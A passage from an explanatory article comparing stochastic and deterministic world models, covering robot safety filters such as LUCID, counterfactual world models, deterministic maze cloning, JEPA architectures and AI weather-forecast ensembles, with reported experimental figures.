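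*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from PlaNet and MuZero to the Dreamer family of agents and to large video generators such as Sora, Genie and Cosmos. DreamerV3, a widely used successor, replaces PlaNet's Gaussians with choices from lists of alternatives, which can represent "left or right" without assigning probability to anything in between. Deterministic latent models also remain in use, for example in the agent TD-MPC2.

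### Fixed physics seen through a camera

A deterministic model can learn that an action does nothing when it actually does something important. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a simulated car whose steering command randomly changes sign. At full lock, the car turns by 0.0625 radians per step in one direction or the other. If both directions are equally likely, the average turn is zero, so a model trained with squared error would predict that the car goes straight whatever the command. The car might then try to steer around an obstacle and hit it.

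Seo and Bajcsy gave the car a stochastic world model and a *safety filter*, which replaces a proposed action if the model predicts that it will lead to failure. Their method, LUCID, looks for the worst outcome that is still plausible:

1. The world model gives a distribution over the next latent state.
2. LUCID considers other distributions that differ from this one by less than a set limit.
3. It excludes latent states that a separate detector finds unlike the training data.
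4. Recordings kept out of the training data determine how strict these tests should be. For the car, the aim is that the real transitions pass the first test throughout at least 99% of new trajectories, and that real latent states pass the second equally often.
5. An adversary picks the remaining distribution that is worst for the robot, and the filter judges the action by that distribution.

The set of distributions is a kind of credal set, but recorded data determine its size. In 1,000 test runs, half of which would have ended in failure under the worst disturbances, the car failed 11.4% of the time with a filter that averaged over predicted futures and 3.8% with LUCID.

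Seo and Bajcsy tested a variant of LUCID that kept the detector but replaced the first test with a limit on the distance from the average prediction. This was the closest they came to testing a deterministic world model. They calibrated the limit in the same way, but the variant classified 79% of the car's safe states as unsafe, compared with 3.7% for LUCID. A margin of error around a single forecast has to be wide enough to cover both possible outcomes, so it also covers many outcomes that cannot happen.

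They then tested a simulated robot arm that had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it and onto a third. In one version, the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied and were hidden from the robot. In another, the physics was fixed, so the remaining uncertainty came from small differences in the blocks' positions and angles that the cameras couldn't reveal, and from imperfections in the learned model. The table gives the results for one of the policies they tested. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

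| Safety filter | Fixed physics: success | Fixed physics: failure | Varying physics: success | Varying physics: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43% | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| average of predicted futures | 60% | 39% | 45% | 54% |
| worst of several sampled futures | 34% | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| worst case without the detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 81% | 18% | 73% | 19% |

Fixing the physics helped the averaging filter, but the robot still failed in 39% of runs. LUCID, which allows for plausible bad outcomes, cut that figure by more than half. This supports the claim that an agent must account for uncertainty even in a deterministic world. LUCID's advantage was smaller with a different policy, where the robot failed in 25% of runs, compared with 35% for the averaging filter. The filter without the detector prevented every failure under fixed physics, but only because it never let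 the robot finish the task.

All the filters used the same stochastic world model, so the experiment compares ways of using probabilities. It doesn't show how a deterministic model would have performed, or how much of the uncertainty came from the cameras rather than from errors in the model. Seo and Bajcsy add that LUCID can't be applied directly to a deterministic world model, because it needs a predicted distribution to modify. They also tested LUCID on a real robot that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without being able to see how slippery the spatula was. Using LUCID to choose between actions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, although with only 20 trials per method.

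### Different actions, similar pictures

A model may predict images well and still be useless for choosing actions. If a robot pushes at an object hidden behind a screen, the camera shows almost the same picture whether the push hits or misses. The model can then give the two actions nearly the same latent future because their images look alike, even though their consequences differ. Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this fault *counterfactual collapse* in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*.

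One remedy starts with a stochastic latent model that has a memory of past observations. During training, the model predicts the results of many different actions from the same starting point. An extra penalty pushes two predicted futures apart if their true outcomes differ and pulls them together if their true outcomes are the same. The most useful training examples are pairs of futures that look alike but end differently.

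Zhou and Zhang compared this model with five others on tasks such as pushing an object that may be hidden and navigating a maze of similar corridors. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Hidden object | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| trained mainly to reconstruct images | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Dreamer-style | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| TD-MPC-style | 65.1 | 67.3 |
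| counterfactual model | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| the same, without the look-alike pairs | 67.5 | 69.1 |

When Zhou and Zhang made the corridors as similar as possible, the counterfactual model still succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 55% for the TD-MPC-style model and 38% for the one trained mainly on images.

These results are only indirect evidence about stochastic models. Dreamer samples its latent states at random, while TD-MPC predicts a single one. The two rival models based on them performed about equally well, with a gap of 2.2 points on the first task that is roughly the size of its standard error, and they also differ in other ways. Most of the counterfactual model's advantage disappeared without the look-alike pairs, which suggests that this advantage depended more on which differences the latent state recorded than on randomness.

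The comparison also favours the new model because its training used the simulator's true outcomes, such as the hidden object's position, and the rival models' training did not. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not tested a rival model given the same information.

### Copying a deterministic maze

A single forecast works best in an environment with fixed rules and a known state. In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce what an agent sees as it moves through two fixed mazes and a fixed Minecraft landscape. Each starting point and series of actions has only one correct sequence of images, so a plausible prediction that differs from that sequence is wrong.

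One model worked directly with the agent's true position and direction, and its error stayed near zero over long sequences. A second model with the same architecture had to learn its own latent state from images, and its errors grew quickly. Xia and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the latent state, not the part of the model that predicts how the state changes.

Because the second model had learned to reconstruct images, it gave similar latent states to places that looked similar, such as two walls of the same colour in different parts of the maze. Its predictions then jumped from one place to the other, and a sequence of 10,000 frames could include thousands in front of a wall. Xia and colleagues reduced the problem with two extra training penalties, one that keeps frames from the same short stretch of movement close together in latent space and one that spreads frames from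 different stretches apart. With these penalties, the error of a small network that predicted the agent's true position and direction from the latent state fell from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze and from 0.106 to 0.058 in the large one.

This is good evidence that an accurate single forecast is possible once the agent knows the state. It's weaker evidence for deterministic networks, because the models Xia and colleagues improved were diffusion models, which generate each prediction from random noise. Those models can still learn to give nearly the same prediction every time when only one is correct. The paper leaves stochastic environments and more complex partially observable ones as unsolved problems.

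Learning the state from images is difficult even in simple deterministic worlds. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They gave each model a recorded series of actions and compared the latent states it predicted with the ones it inferred from the real observations. With a perfect model, the two would agree at every step.

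On the cart task, the predictions of models trained on images diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. These models recorded positions well but were less accurate about velocities, which they had to infer from several images. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards in some cases where their predictions were poor. A high score on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, whether it is stochastic or deterministic.

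### Ignoring unpredictable detail

A deterministic model can also avoid the averaging problem by not predicting the uncertain parts of the future. This is the idea behind *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns each observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding instead of the next image. The encoder can leave out details such as the random dots on a television, so a single forecast of the rest may be accurate.

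LeWM is a model of this kind that also takes actions into account. According to *JEPA-x* (2026), its training penalty is

‖g(Z, a) − z′‖² + βΩ

where g is the predictor, Z the recent embeddings, a the planned actions and z′ the embedding of what actually comes next. Without the second term, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every observation the same embedding. The term Ω prevents this by pushing the embeddings to spread out in all directions, and β sets how strongly it does so.

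Embeddings can be spread out and still omit information the agent needs. If the embedding includes the ball's side, as +1 or −1, the best single forecast is 0 and the average squared error is 1. If the encoder leaves the side out, that error disappears. The first term therefore rewards the encoder for leaving out the fact that a robot near the wedge needs to know. Zhu likewise warns that a learned representation may keep what is easy to predict and lose what matters for planning. Zhu calls a representation *control sufficient* if an agent that uses it can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

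Recording the agent's belief in the embedding would not fully solve the problem. In the earlier example, the door is unlocked with probability 0.6, and the robot can inspect it before choosing a route. Inspecting it will change the robot's belief to 1 with probability 0.6 or to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average belief stays at 0.6. A predictor trained with squared error would therefore forecast that inspecting the door leaves the belief unchanged. Unless the robot learned the benefit of inspecting some other way, it would have no reason to do it, even though inspecting was worth 2.4.

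A deterministic JEPA is a good choice when the unpredictable details do not matter to the agent's decisions, but it is risky when the agent must prepare for several outcomes or decide whether to gather information.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, add chance to a JEPA that fills in hidden parts of photographs. In their example, a hidden patch between pavement, a parked car and open sky could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. The predictor receives an extra variable z that stands for the missing information:

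1. During training, one network sees both the visible and the hidden parts and outputs a distribution for z.
2. A second network outputs its own distribution for z from the visible part alone.
3. The predictor uses a sample from the first distribution to forecast the hidden part's embedding.
4. The training penalty is the squared error of this forecast plus a multiple of the difference between the two distributions. The second term discourages z from simply carrying the answer.
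5. After training, the model draws z from the second distribution, and different draws give different completions.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that the stochastic model's uncertainty is higher where its errors are larger, and that its representations are at least as useful for other tasks as those of the deterministic version. If this holds up, the deterministic version's simplicity gives it little advantage in accuracy. But the main comparisons come from single training runs, and they use photographs, so they don't involve choosing actions.

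### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters use nearly deterministic equations, but their measurements of the atmosphere's current state are incomplete and small differences grow quickly. Since 1992, major forecasting centres have therefore run *ensembles*, in which they repeat the forecast from slightly different starting conditions. An agent might combine many deterministic hypotheses in a similar way.

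The first AI models to rival physics-based weather models made single forecasts. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) introduced GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based single forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But they trained it with squared error, which they acknowledge encourages it to blur its predictions when the weather is uncertain. If a storm might take either of two tracks, a blurred forecast shows a weaker storm spread over both.

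Running a deterministic learned model from many starting points doesn't necessarily produce a good ensemble. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that the AI model it tested did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small initial differences, so its forecasts would stay too close together.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) instead trained a diffusion model, GenCast, to generate many different forecasts from the same recent weather. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, they report that it beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. This figure isn't directly comparable with GraphCast's 90%, because GraphCast was compared with a different system and scored by a different method.

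Other ensemble models train directly on the *continuous ranked probability score*, which rewards forecasts whose spread matches the actual uncertainty. The score, where lower is better, is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn independently. For the ball at the wedge, always predicting the centre scores 1, and always predicting the same side scores 1 on average. Predicting each side half the time scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. Training on this score therefore encourages a network to keep the two futures separate.

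The European Centre put a single-forecast AI model into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version, trained on a score of this kind, in July 2025. It runs both alongside its physics-based forecasts and reports that the AI ensemble is up to 20% better than the physics-based one on some measures. In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble and a combined ensemble of 62 forecasts, half from AI and half from physics-based models. A single forecast takes less computation and is easier to read, but the centres use ensembles to estimate how likely a storm is to arrive, which someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know.
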